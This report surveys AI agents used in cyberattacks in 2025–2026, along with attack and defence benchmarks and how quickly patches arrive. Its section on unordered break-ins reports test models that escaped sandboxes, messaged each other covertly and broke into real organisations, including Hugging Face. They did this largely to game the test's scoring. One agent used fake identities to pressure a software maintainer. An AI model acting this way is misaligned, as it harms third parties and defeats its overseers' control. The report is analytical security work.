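Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the groups it describes used Claude in attacks on organisations.

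| Group | Who directed it | Scale | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Suspected Russian state spies | More than 20 organisations targeted | Ran parts of intrusions and rebuilt malware that security products had detected |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, including two students | About 50 organisations targeted | Looked for unknown flaws without supervision and helped with intrusions |
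| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Data from about 200 organisations stolen through one supplier | Did nearly all the work in that operation |
| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Tested websites for flaws and exploited them without supervision |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 breached | Explored systems, reviewed code and checked findings |

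The groups gave their agents different amounts of freedom. In GTG-20006, a person made each targeting decision. In the last three operations in the table, agents worked for hours or days with little supervision. Across the cases, people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money.

One person can now run a campaign against dozens of organisations. GTG-50029, the activist, got inside a third of its targets, which included political parties, media organisations and think tanks in Europe. The state-backed GTG-1002 had only a handful of successes against about 30 targets. This doesn't mean that the activist was more capable, since GTG-1002 targeted large technology companies and governments, which are probably harder to break into.

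More autonomy didn't necessarily mean more damage. Anthropic reports that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious breaches. In its view, agents mainly reduce the effort an attack takes, so attackers can go after victims that weren't worth it before.

GTG-10007 also used AI to find flaws, as defenders do. One of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a month. Anthropic doesn't say how many were real, and the experience of curl's maintainers is a reason not to count them all. In separate research on a major security product, the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws on its own test systems.

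Anthropic published internet addresses and other indicators for several of these cases, which partly answers the complaint about its 2025 report. It also says it chose the most notable cases and that they aren't typical, so they show what some attackers were doing by summer 2026 but not how common such attacks were.

### The PaperCut campaign

The largest well-documented campaign began on 31 August 2026. An operator who probably speaks Russian used hundreds of agents to attack PaperCut, a program for managing printers, four days after its maker published a security warning. GreyNoise, a security company that runs internet sensors to attract and observe attackers, had tracked one of the operator's addresses since early July because of earlier attacks. The agents used OpenAI's Codex software with a language model from DeepSeek.

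The operator started with an empty workspace. Within four hours, the agents had developed exploits, tested them on a practice network and broken into a real server in Australia. Two hours and 20 minutes later, they had full domain control there, which means administrator control over an organisation's whole network of accounts and computers. The main campaign began the next morning. The agents broke into 11 organisations in the first 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour.

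By the end of 2 September, they had broken into at least 440 servers. GreyNoise identified 395 of the affected organisations, in 48 countries. Educational institutions ran 204 of the servers, probably because many of them use PaperCut.

| How far the agents got | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the server | 440 | 100% |
| Collected credentials | 280 | 64% |
| Took system or network secrets | 147 | 33% |
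| Gained full domain control | 12 | 3% |

Stealing credentials is a form of data theft, so at least 280 of these cases were intrusions, not just first access. The 3% is harder to interpret because the operator had not followed up on every break-in when GreyNoise last looked, and GreyNoise doesn't report how many attempts at full control failed. The number of successful attempts may also be 13, because GreyNoise's timeline includes full control of the first Australian victim's network, while its table by country lists none in Australia. Successful attempts took the agents between 5 and 144 minutes.

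The operator directed the campaign, and the agents asked for permission to continue at least once. But they adapted to problems, and once found and fixed a bug in their own tools. The operator had given them a list of 28 countries to avoid, beginning with Russia and China, but 20 of the 440 servers were in eight of those countries, including nine in South Africa, five in Brazil and one in China. GreyNoise doesn't know why the agents ignored the list.

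GreyNoise does not know what the operator planned to do with the access. Earlier attackers who broke into PaperCut servers went on to extort their victims, but this operator may have meant to sell the access. GreyNoise worked with other security companies to warn the victims. Ordinary defences stopped some of the activity, and in at least one case a firewall from the network company Cloudflare blocked the attack.

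### Official reports in autumn 2026

More reports followed within weeks. On 17 September, Fadilpašić reported in *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans before accessing files* (2026) that an agent had reached files and data at a company in Spain, and that investigators were still working there. In October, the security company TrendAI described three campaigns that were automated to different degrees. One used an attack tool with 44 agents against targets in Japan, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).

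In late November, Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed the country's first five attacks by AI agents. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four succeeded. Three of the five targets were operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity and water suppliers, and the attackers got into two of them. The agency reported no major disruption. It didn't name the victims, and nobody knows who was behind the attacks.

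Four successes in five attacks is probably not a typical rate, because all the victims came forward voluntarily, and an organisation that blocks an attack may never realise that an agent was involved or see any reason to report it. The Swiss agency also said that the number of AI attack tools freely available online had nearly doubled since October, but that figure doesn't measure how many people use them.

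Italy's national incident response team described campaigns in which agents broke into many systems within a few hours. In the same week, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in Britain since September. Some of these attacks took down online services, and others gave attackers access for further activity by agents. "AI-assisted" is broader than "autonomous", so the British statement covers attacks in which a person made most of the decisions.

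### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In 2026, AI models also attacked real organisations during tests run by their developers or by a government institute, AISI. The institute had deliberately given the models it tested internet access, Anthropic and its testing partner had left a connection open by mistake, and OpenAI's agents got out of their test by exploiting flaws in a service meant to limit their access.

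The earliest known cases date from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models each broke into an organisation during testing. The models were instructed to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network and were wrongly told that they had no internet access.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It accessed several hundred rows of the company's data and continued even after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. It then used credentials stolen from that company to extend its attack. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

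Anthropic discovered the break-ins only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after hearing about OpenAI's incident. Six of the runs had led to break-ins at three organisations. By the time Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

#### Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI's incident was much larger. The company was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that involve exploiting software flaws. Some agents inferred that Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, might have material that would help with their tasks. According to OpenAI, agents began reaching the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private collections of code and gained administrator-level access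 to part of its computing system. They gained that access less than 13 hours after getting into the first server.

OpenAI let two safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour. METR (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The most common motive for joining in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could trick it.

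OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but they saw no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service they were using to communicate. Engineers found that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They blocked the known routes and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

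Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack. The company tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It used an open-weight model instead and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* says that Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it.

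OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July, about activity on its internal systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files, and the two companies realised that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, a week after the agents' attack ended.

Hugging Face first reported a breach involving a limited set of internal data and several credentials, including some for its cloud systems, but no sign that anyone had altered its public models. OpenAI later described a more serious breach that also involved private code and credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging. METR and Redwood couldn't determine how much the agents took because their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour. OpenAI supplied their data, nearly all of it from 7–13 July.

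News coverage often said the agents had gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a computer security professor, disagrees in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, arguing that the system did what it was asked and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the word fits because the agents went far beyond what OpenAI intended. They disagree more about the word than about what happened. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face or approved any step, so the intrusion was more autonomous than any documented criminal campaign. But OpenAI had turned off safeguards and was running hundreds of copies of a model that the public couldn't use, so the incident doesn't show what an ordinary attacker could have done in July 2026.

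#### AISI's tests, 25–28 July 2026

Less than two weeks later, Britain's AISI had an incident of its own while comparing seven models on two cyber ranges. The *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Most came from one agent's sustained efforts, so they weren't 19 separate attacks.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. The team found no harm from them, though some actions had limited effects outside the test. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had made the task seem impossible to solve within the permitted limits. Other agents went beyond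 those limits even when they had everything they needed.

The AISI incident shows that agents can choose real people as targets without being told to, but it doesn't count as a successful intrusion. AISI's rate of about one run in 12 isn't comparable with Anthropic's of about one in 23,500. AISI counted any serious action outside the test's limits, while Anthropic counted break-ins, and most of Anthropic's runs were different kinds of test.

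### How reliable is the record?

Attackers rarely publish their successes, so the known cases are the ones someone else noticed. Anthropic could find GTG-1002 because the group used Anthropic's own service. It would have seen nothing if the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers. Unit 42 learned of the Zhuhai operator because an agent shared the wrong folder, and GreyNoise could follow the PaperCut campaign because the operator kept using an address GreyNoise already knew. Attackers who make fewer mistakes are probably underrepresented, and their agents may do better than those in the published cases.

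Victims can miss attacks too, as the organisations in Anthropic's tests did. Even when they notice an attack, they may not be able to tell an agent from a person. Italy's incident response team warns that each of an agent's actions can look like normal traffic on its own. The first attacks therefore probably happened before the first known ones, and there are almost certainly more victims than are known.

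Other biases make agents look more capable than they are. Companies that sell AI or security products benefit from attention to AI attacks, and some attackers may want to impress people by claiming to use autonomous agents. Investigators can also mistake speed for independence. The PaperCut agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, but an ordinary script can repeat a finished exploit just as fast. Logs of an agent changing its plan after a failure, such as those from Zhuhai and the Hugging Face attack, are much better evidence of autonomy.

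On the four-stage scale, attack agents reached field use in September 2025 if Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 is accurate. It probably is, because other companies have since documented similar operations. Readers who require evidence from more than one company could instead use July 2026, when Hugging Face and OpenAI traced the same intrusion from separate records. Those who also require that a person ordered the attack could use 31 August 2026, the date of the PaperCut campaign, for which GreyNoise published addresses and file fingerprints that others can check.

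Anthropic's cases show that spies, criminals and an activist were using agents by summer 2026, and the NCSC dates the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. Autumn 2026 is therefore the best available estimate of when attackers began using agents at scale, though the evidence comes more from official statements than from published counts.

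## Is the same model better at attacking or at defending?

When people first use a tool depends on money and publicity as well as skill, so testing one model at both attacking and defending the same software gives a cleaner comparison. In 2025, models with good coding tools were much better at fixing a known flaw than at exploiting it, but that lead disappeared in a contest where the fix also had to keep a service running. Exploit-writing improved very quickly in 2026.

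### Forty flaws with prices attached

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from 40 flaws in 25 real systems. Each flaw had earned its finder a reward of between $10 and $30,485. One flaw, in the AI developer platform Lunary, let any user delete another organisation's project because the code never checked who owned it.

Agents faced three tasks for each flaw, with up to three attempts at each task. In the detect task, the agent got the code and a running copy of the system, but no hint about what was wrong. Success usually meant writing an exploit that worked on the flawed version and failed on a patched one. In the exploit task, the agent got a description of the flaw and had to use it, in Lunary's case by deleting someone else's project. In the patch task, it got a similar description and had to change the code so that the researchers' exploit failed while the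 system's tests still passed.

| Agent and model | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| Codex with o4-mini | 5% | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Basic agent with o3 | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
| Basic agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |

Whether a model was better at attacking or defending depended partly on the software it ran in. OpenAI's o3 patched 90% of the flaws when it ran in Codex, but 35% in a basic agent that could only run typed commands. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better at patching than exploiting in Claude Code and slightly better at exploiting in the basic agent, though the basic agent also used the model's extended reasoning mode. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because Codex and Claude Code come with code-editing tools, which help with patches but not necessarily with exploits.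 Codex also refused to continue 14.1% of the time with o3 and 11.2% with o4-mini, which may have lowered some attack scores.

Whether the model is better at attacking or defending also depends on who has to find the flaw. When both sides had a description of each flaw, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the basic agent exploited 27 of the 40 flaws and patched 24. Without a description, it exploited only 2, while the defender still had a description that a real maintainer might not have. The exploit and patch scores with descriptions are a reasonable match for an N-day, which both sides can read about. For a zero-day, both sides have to find the flaw first, and no agent scored above 12.5% on the detect task.

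Success rates also don't show how much each flaw matters. Codex with o3 found flaws worth $3,720 and patched flaws worth $14,152. No agent's patches were worth more than $14,422 in total, so apparently none fixed the flaw with the $30,485 reward.

### When the service has to stay up

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) had agents attack and defend at the same time in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a hacking practice platform. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable computers. Each team ran two agents on Claude Sonnet 4, one to attack the other team's computer and one to protect its own. Matches lasted 15 minutes, and a team lost points if its services went down.

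| Standard of success | Teams, of 46 |
|---|---|
| Attacker gets in | 13 (28%) |
| Attacker captures a user's secret | 6 (13%) |
| Attacker captures the administrator's secret | 1 (2%) |
| Defender patches at least one flaw | 25 (54%) |
| Defender patches and keeps services fully available | 11 (24%) |
| Defender also keeps every intruder out | 7 (15%) |

Defenders lead 25 to 13 if a patch alone counts as success. But a patch can disrupt the service it is meant to protect. An agent might fix the badge program's missing check, for example, but take the registration page offline. Of the 25 teams that patched a flaw, 14 failed to keep their services fully available. Excluding those teams leaves defenders nearly level with attackers, at 11 to 13. If defenders must also keep every intruder out, attackers lead 13 to 7. That becomes a 7 to 1 lead for defenders if an attack counts only when it captures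 the administrator's secret.

Balassone and colleagues present the results as evidence against the claim that AI favours attackers. The defenders' lead on patching alone is unlikely to be due to chance, but neither of the stricter comparisons with initial access shows a statistically significant difference. With only 46 teams, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two sides were equal. For defenders who kept services up, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers.

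The contest also gave defenders some advantages. They started with the administrator's password, while attackers had only the computer's network address and little time for a multi-step attack. Some of the seven complete defences may have succeeded only because the opposing agent never found a way in. But defenders often caused their own outages by changing settings unrelated to the flaw. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the results don't show what fully independent agents would have done.

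### Finding and exploiting flaws in smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold and transfer money, so a successful exploit can steal funds immediately. In February 2026, OpenAI and the cryptocurrency companies Paradigm and OtterSec released EVMbench, a test built from 120 flaws from 40 past code audits. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) describe the test's results and rerun part of it in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*.

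EVMbench also has detect, patch and exploit tasks. For detection, another AI model compares the agent's report with the auditors' findings. A patch must stop the test exploits without breaking the original tests. An exploit must produce the right change, such as moving money out of the contract, on a private copy of a blockchain. The best agents detected 45.6% of the flaws and exploited 72.2% of a selected subset. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 patched 90.2% when it got a hint about which mechanism was broken. EVMbench concludes that finding flaws was a bigger obstacle than fixing or exploiting them.

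The rerun, in February and March 2026, covered 26 combinations of models, settings and agent software but left out patching. Claude Opus 4.6 detected 47.5% of the flaws, close to the original record, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best exploit score, 61.1%. Peng and colleagues worried that the models might remember the audits, most of which were public when the models were trained, so they added 22 real attacks that happened after mid-February, too late for any of the models to have learned about them.

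On these new cases, Opus 4.6 detected 13 of the 20 flaws for which it received a grade. Five agents tried to exploit all 22 flaws, with six hours for each. None of the 110 attempts made a profit. The agents often failed to combine borrowing, approvals and transfers across several contracts. Exploitation was therefore harder than detection, the opposite of EVMbench's conclusion. The new cases also required more of an attacker than EVMbench did, so memory alone may not explain the difference.

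That zero may not have lasted long. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, reports that Mythos Preview later exploited every contract Anthropic tested from its own set of 405. But attackers had exploited those contracts between 2020 and 2025, so the model could have learned about some of the attacks in training.

### Exploit scores rose quickly in 2026

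Two tests from May 2026 measure what happens after someone has found a flaw. In Wang, Schiller and colleagues' *ExploitGym* (2026), the agent starts with a proof of vulnerability and has two hours to turn it into an exploit that runs unauthorised code. In the badge example, it would receive the 5,000-letter name that crashes the program and have to change it so that it takes control of the server. The test uses 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8 (the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages).

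To succeed, the agent must retrieve a secret that it can't reach without such an exploit. A second AI agent then checks that the first used the intended flaw and not an easier one. The main results come from runs with several standard protections turned off. Wang and colleagues found that turning them on substantially reduced success but didn't stop the models completely.

*ExploitBench*, by Lee and Brumley (2026), tests AI agents on 41 flaws in V8, with the normal protections left on. The agent receives the published patch, as an attacker studying a new fix would. The benchmark scores up to 16 abilities in order, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the agent's own, which shows where each model gets stuck. Eight publicly available models could often cause a crash, but only one of them, GPT-5.5, ran its own code, and it did so on one flaw. Mythos Preview, which was not public,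 ran its own code on 18 of the 41.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of that model, gives newer scores on both tests.

| Model | Scores published | ExploitGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2026 | 1.7% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | May 2026 | 6.0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 13.4% | ran code on 1 of 41 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 17.5% | ran code on 18 of 41 |
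| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 22.0% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 30.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 42.4% | 100% |

The May and September figures may come from different test conditions, and the ExploitBench percentages may include partial progress up the ladder, but the rise is too large to dismiss. GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym may also be closer to the maximum possible score than it appears. The test's creators told Epoch AI that only about 60–70% of the flaws allow an attacker to run code, even with protections off. If the true figure is 65%, GPT-6 Astra exploited about two-thirds of the exploitable flaws.

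The perfect score on ExploitBench should be read cautiously because models may have learned about old flaws in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) therefore reports results on a new version, built from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. Memory may explain some of the drop, but the new flaws may also be harder to exploit, because ExploitBench uses flaws that experts know or strongly suspect can let an attacker run code, and a serious flaw may not meet that standard. GPT-6 Astra's lead over the older model was much larger on the new set, so memory is unlikely to explain its improvement. GPT-6 Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test, although its task was to exploit known flaws.

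### A clear jump in exploiting, an unclear one in finding

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index to see whether Mythos Preview was a leap. On this index, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Epoch AI thinks some sceptics saw little difference between the two because they looked at results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

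The index mostly measures exploit-writing, and only one of its tests explicitly covers defence. In that test, models write rules for detecting attacks, which is different from finding or patching flaws.

Epoch AI found no public test of finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it counted the serious flaws published for 21 organisations' software. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Selected organisations got access to Mythos Preview in April, but Anthropic also offered them and others up to $100 million in credits to use its models. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. AISLE says that some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

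Epoch AI concludes that the model was clearly better at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them may be mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. This would still help defenders, because checking reports takes up so much of maintainers' time. Writing an exploit is one way to check a report, so some of the improvement in attack skills also makes defensive work easier.

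### Newer tests of defence

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find a flaw, prove it with a crashing input and then patch it. The test uses 920 real flaws in 139 open-source projects. The typical project has over 600,000 lines of code, and the typical fix changes seven lines. Agents were good at writing patches but often failed to find or prove the flaw.

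This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement, also from June 2026, that the main difficulty had shifted from finding flaws to patching them, but they can both be true if patches are easy to write and slow to verify. A patch succeeds on a benchmark once it passes the tests, whereas a maintainer has to be convinced that it is correct.

In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) show that agents' success rates depend heavily on what counts as a successful patch. They tested 11 patching agents, including the top three systems from DARPA's 2025 final, on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. The best three agents stopped the original crash in more than 97% of cases. Their scores fell to 75–82% when the patch also had to stop related crashing inputs, and to about half when the program also had to keep working properly on ordinary inputs. The researchers chose flaws whose proper fix lies away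 from the point of the crash, so agents would probably do better on an average flaw. The result still fits the DARPA final, where experts rejected many patches that had passed every automatic check.

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a defender's whole job. Its 250 tasks use real open-source projects in which the researchers planted new flaws. The agent is told what the system does and what kinds of threat it faces, but not what is wrong, where, or how many places need fixing. It has an hour to block the researchers' exploits without breaking the software.

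Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67.1% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 64.2%. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 57.6% at about four cents per attempt, versus $1.85 for Opus 5.5, so a project could afford to run it routinely. Refusals by a model's safety filters counted as failures, so the scores may understate what some models can do.

GPT-6 Astra's scores of 64.2% here and 42.4% on ExploitGym don't show that it is better at defending, because the two tests use different flaws and time limits, and some of ExploitGym's flaws are impossible to exploit in the required way. On ExploitBench, the same model scored 100%. None of these scores comes from giving a late-2026 model both jobs on the same flaws, so they don't show which job it does better.

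### What equal scores would mean

Even in a perfectly matched test, an attacker could check its results more easily than a defender could. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that an attacker can see when an exploit has worked, whereas a patch can stop one exploit and leave others open. An attacker can therefore try many times and keep the attempt that succeeds, while a defender who generates several patches still has to work out which one is right, if any.

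A model with equal success rates at attacking and defending can still produce very unequal results. If it succeeds at either job 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, an attacker with five tries at one flaw would succeed at least once 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵), while a defender with one try at each of five flaws would fix them all only 8% of the time (0.6⁵).

A model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, though, so real attempts are not independent. Opus 5.5's results on CWE-bench show how much this matters.

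| Over four attempts at each task | If every task were equally hard | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds at least once | 99% | 79% |
| Succeeds every time | 20% | 53% |

These are repair tasks, so the figures don't measure attack skill. But if exploits follow the same pattern, attackers gain less from retrying than the simple calculation suggests, and defenders suffer less from inconsistency. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent, succeeding every time on 138 tasks compared with 132 for Opus 5.5, but it succeeded at least once on only 73% of tasks. A company that applied patches without checking them would have reason to prefer GPT-6 Astra, while one that could test and reject bad patches might get more from Opus 5.5.

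Failure also harms defenders more than attackers. A bad patch can take down the service it was meant to protect, which may have happened to some of the 14 teams that lost availability in the Hack The Box matches. Yet a defender who misses one flaw hasn't necessarily lost, because the attacker still has to find it and finish the intrusion before anyone intervenes. If a model scored equally well at attack and defence, attackers would therefore have the greatest advantage against organisations with many unrepaired flaws and nobody watching the network.

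## Do fixes reach computers before attackers do?

Fixes often arrive too late for the flaws attackers want most. In 2025 and 2026, attackers targeted several serious flaws within hours of publication. In October 2026, someone tried to exploit a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, four days before the fix came out. Defenders had used AI to find the first flaw two months earlier.

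### From a report to a protected computer

Maintainers have to write a fix, put it in a release and wait for users to install it. The first of these delays is unusually well documented for the PHP flaws, which could let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. The security company Wiz found one of the flaws on 19 August 2026 with its own search tool and models from Google and OpenAI. Within two days it had confirmed attacks on Drupal and WordPress, two popular systems for running websites. According to a timeline on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Wiz reported the flaws on 24 August, and the PHP team acknowledged the reports on 21 September and published the fixes on 21 October.

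The repair took 58 days from the report, and work on the fix didn't begin for the first 28. Some projects can move much faster. SQLite's developers fixed Big Sleep's first find on the day it was reported. PHP's team had a bigger job because it prepared patches for seven versions of the language, including three it no longer supported, according to OffSeq, a site that tracks vulnerabilities.

The next delay is between writing a fix and releasing it, and this work often happens in public. Willison (2026) reports that Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, says discussing a fix normally takes a few days and a release within a week or two is reasonable. Companies that work in private can be quicker. According to field notes by rfxn, cPanel, which makes software for managing web servers, released a patch in April 2026 four and a half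 hours after warning hosting companies of a flaw.

Delays in numbering flaws in the public catalogue can add weeks to the time a fix takes to reach computers, because administrators use those numbers to work out which machines need an update. The file-copying program rclone used to get a number in two or three days. By August 2026 the wait was three to four weeks, and rclone was publishing fixes without one. Some fixes also have to be added to other companies' products. For example, a firewall that contains PHP stays vulnerable until its maker releases an update that includes the fixed version of PHP.

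The delay in installing fixes is the hardest to measure, but the PHP case suggests that it varies widely. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), a running collection of reports on the flaws, quotes the web host DreamHost as saying it had updated its entire network within about a day of the release. OffSeq put the number of servers still vulnerable in the millions, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) noted that many servers run outdated versions of PHP.

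DreamHost could act quickly because one company controlled all the machines. Elsewhere, an administrator may have to test the update, get approval and wait for a time when the service can safely go down. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists defenders' greater bureaucracy and need for reliability among attackers' advantages.

A firewall can sometimes block an attack until the patch is installed, but it may not protect everyone at once. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) describes a serious WordPress flaw that the project fixed on 17 July 2026. Wordfence, which makes a firewall for WordPress sites, protected its paying customers that day and its free users on 16 August. Attacks began on the evening of 17 July, so free users who hadn't updated WordPress went 30 days without the firewall's protection against them.

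### How soon attacks begin

The most widely quoted measure is Google's mean time to exploit, the average number of days from a patch to the first known attack. It was 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means attacks began, on average, before the patch existed.

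Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) concludes from the mean of −7 days that attackers now routinely strike before a patch is out, but the mean alone doesn't establish that. Suppose attackers start using nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth flaw 97 days before it. The mean is (9 × 3 − 97) / 10, or −7 days, even though nine of the ten patches came out before the attacks. A median would be more informative, because one flaw exploited long before its patch could not move it so far.

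Mandiant (2026), Google's incident-response company, says the report's figures come from its investigations of targeted attacks in 2025. They therefore cover flaws that attackers chose to use against the organisations it investigated, and most published flaws may never be attacked. AI agents can't explain most of the long decline, because the average had already fallen by 64 of the 70 days by 2024, the year before the first documented campaign in which agents broke into organisations.

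Attackers' use of zero-days was fairly steady until recently. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, the security company Rapid7 (2026) saw the number of newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation rise from 71 to 146. The two counts use different methods, but the contrast suggests that much of the growth in exploitation in 2025 came from flaws that attackers learned about after they were made public.

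Both kinds of attack increased in 2026. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports Google's finding that disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August. Attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. That is nearly three times the earlier average, but one month is too little to show a lasting change.

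Individual cases show the speed more clearly. They include the cPanel, WordPress and PHP flaws. CJ Moses of Amazon describes another case, React2Shell, a flaw in the web-development toolkit React.

| Flaw | Made public | First sign of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, in OpenSSL | 7 April 2014 | Less than 24 hours after the fix |
| React2Shell | 3 December 2025 | Within hours of disclosure |
| cPanel | 28 April 2026 | Public exploit 22 hours after the patch |
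| WordPress | 17 July 2026 | Within hours of the patch |
| PHP | 21 October 2026 | Four days before the patch |

Long before AI agents existed, attackers could exploit a flaw within a day of its disclosure, as they did with Heartbleed, at least when the flaw was famous and the software was used almost everywhere. Attacks before disclosure aren't new either. In 2025 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, caught attackers using flaws in Citrix and Cisco products before the public knew about them. If AI has changed this pattern, it has more likely increased the number of flaws attacked this early than the speed of the fastest attacks.

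The PHP date comes from MadPot, Amazon's worldwide network of decoy machines, which records attempted attacks. Amazon couldn't tell whether the attempt of 17 October would have worked on a real server, or how the attacker had learned of the flaws. At least two security firms had already reported them to PHP, so an attacker could plausibly have found them too, but someone may also have leaked them.

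Successful attacks followed soon after the release. The security company Dream found traces of an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken over 25 servers, some in a US government-affiliated environment. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, counts 24 firewalls in four countries, probably in the same campaign. But the wave of attacks that many administrators feared didn't come at first, SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One explanation in Tsai's collection is that the exploit tends to fail on busy servers because other visitors' requests interfere with it. A quirk of the flaw, rather than timely patching by most administrators, may therefore partly explain why the damage stayed limited.

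### What a patch gives away

Attackers can use a patch to find the mistake it fixes. Anyone can compare the badge program before and after its update. If the only change is a line that rejects names longer than 20 letters, longer names must have done something harmful in the old version. An attacker then only has to work out how to exploit that mistake, without searching the whole program for it.

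Maintainers can't release a fix without giving away clues to the flaw, because users need the new code. Withholding the source code helps only a little. rfxn's engineers worked out the flaw from the finished program on the evening cPanel released its patch, in their case to write better rules for blocking attacks.

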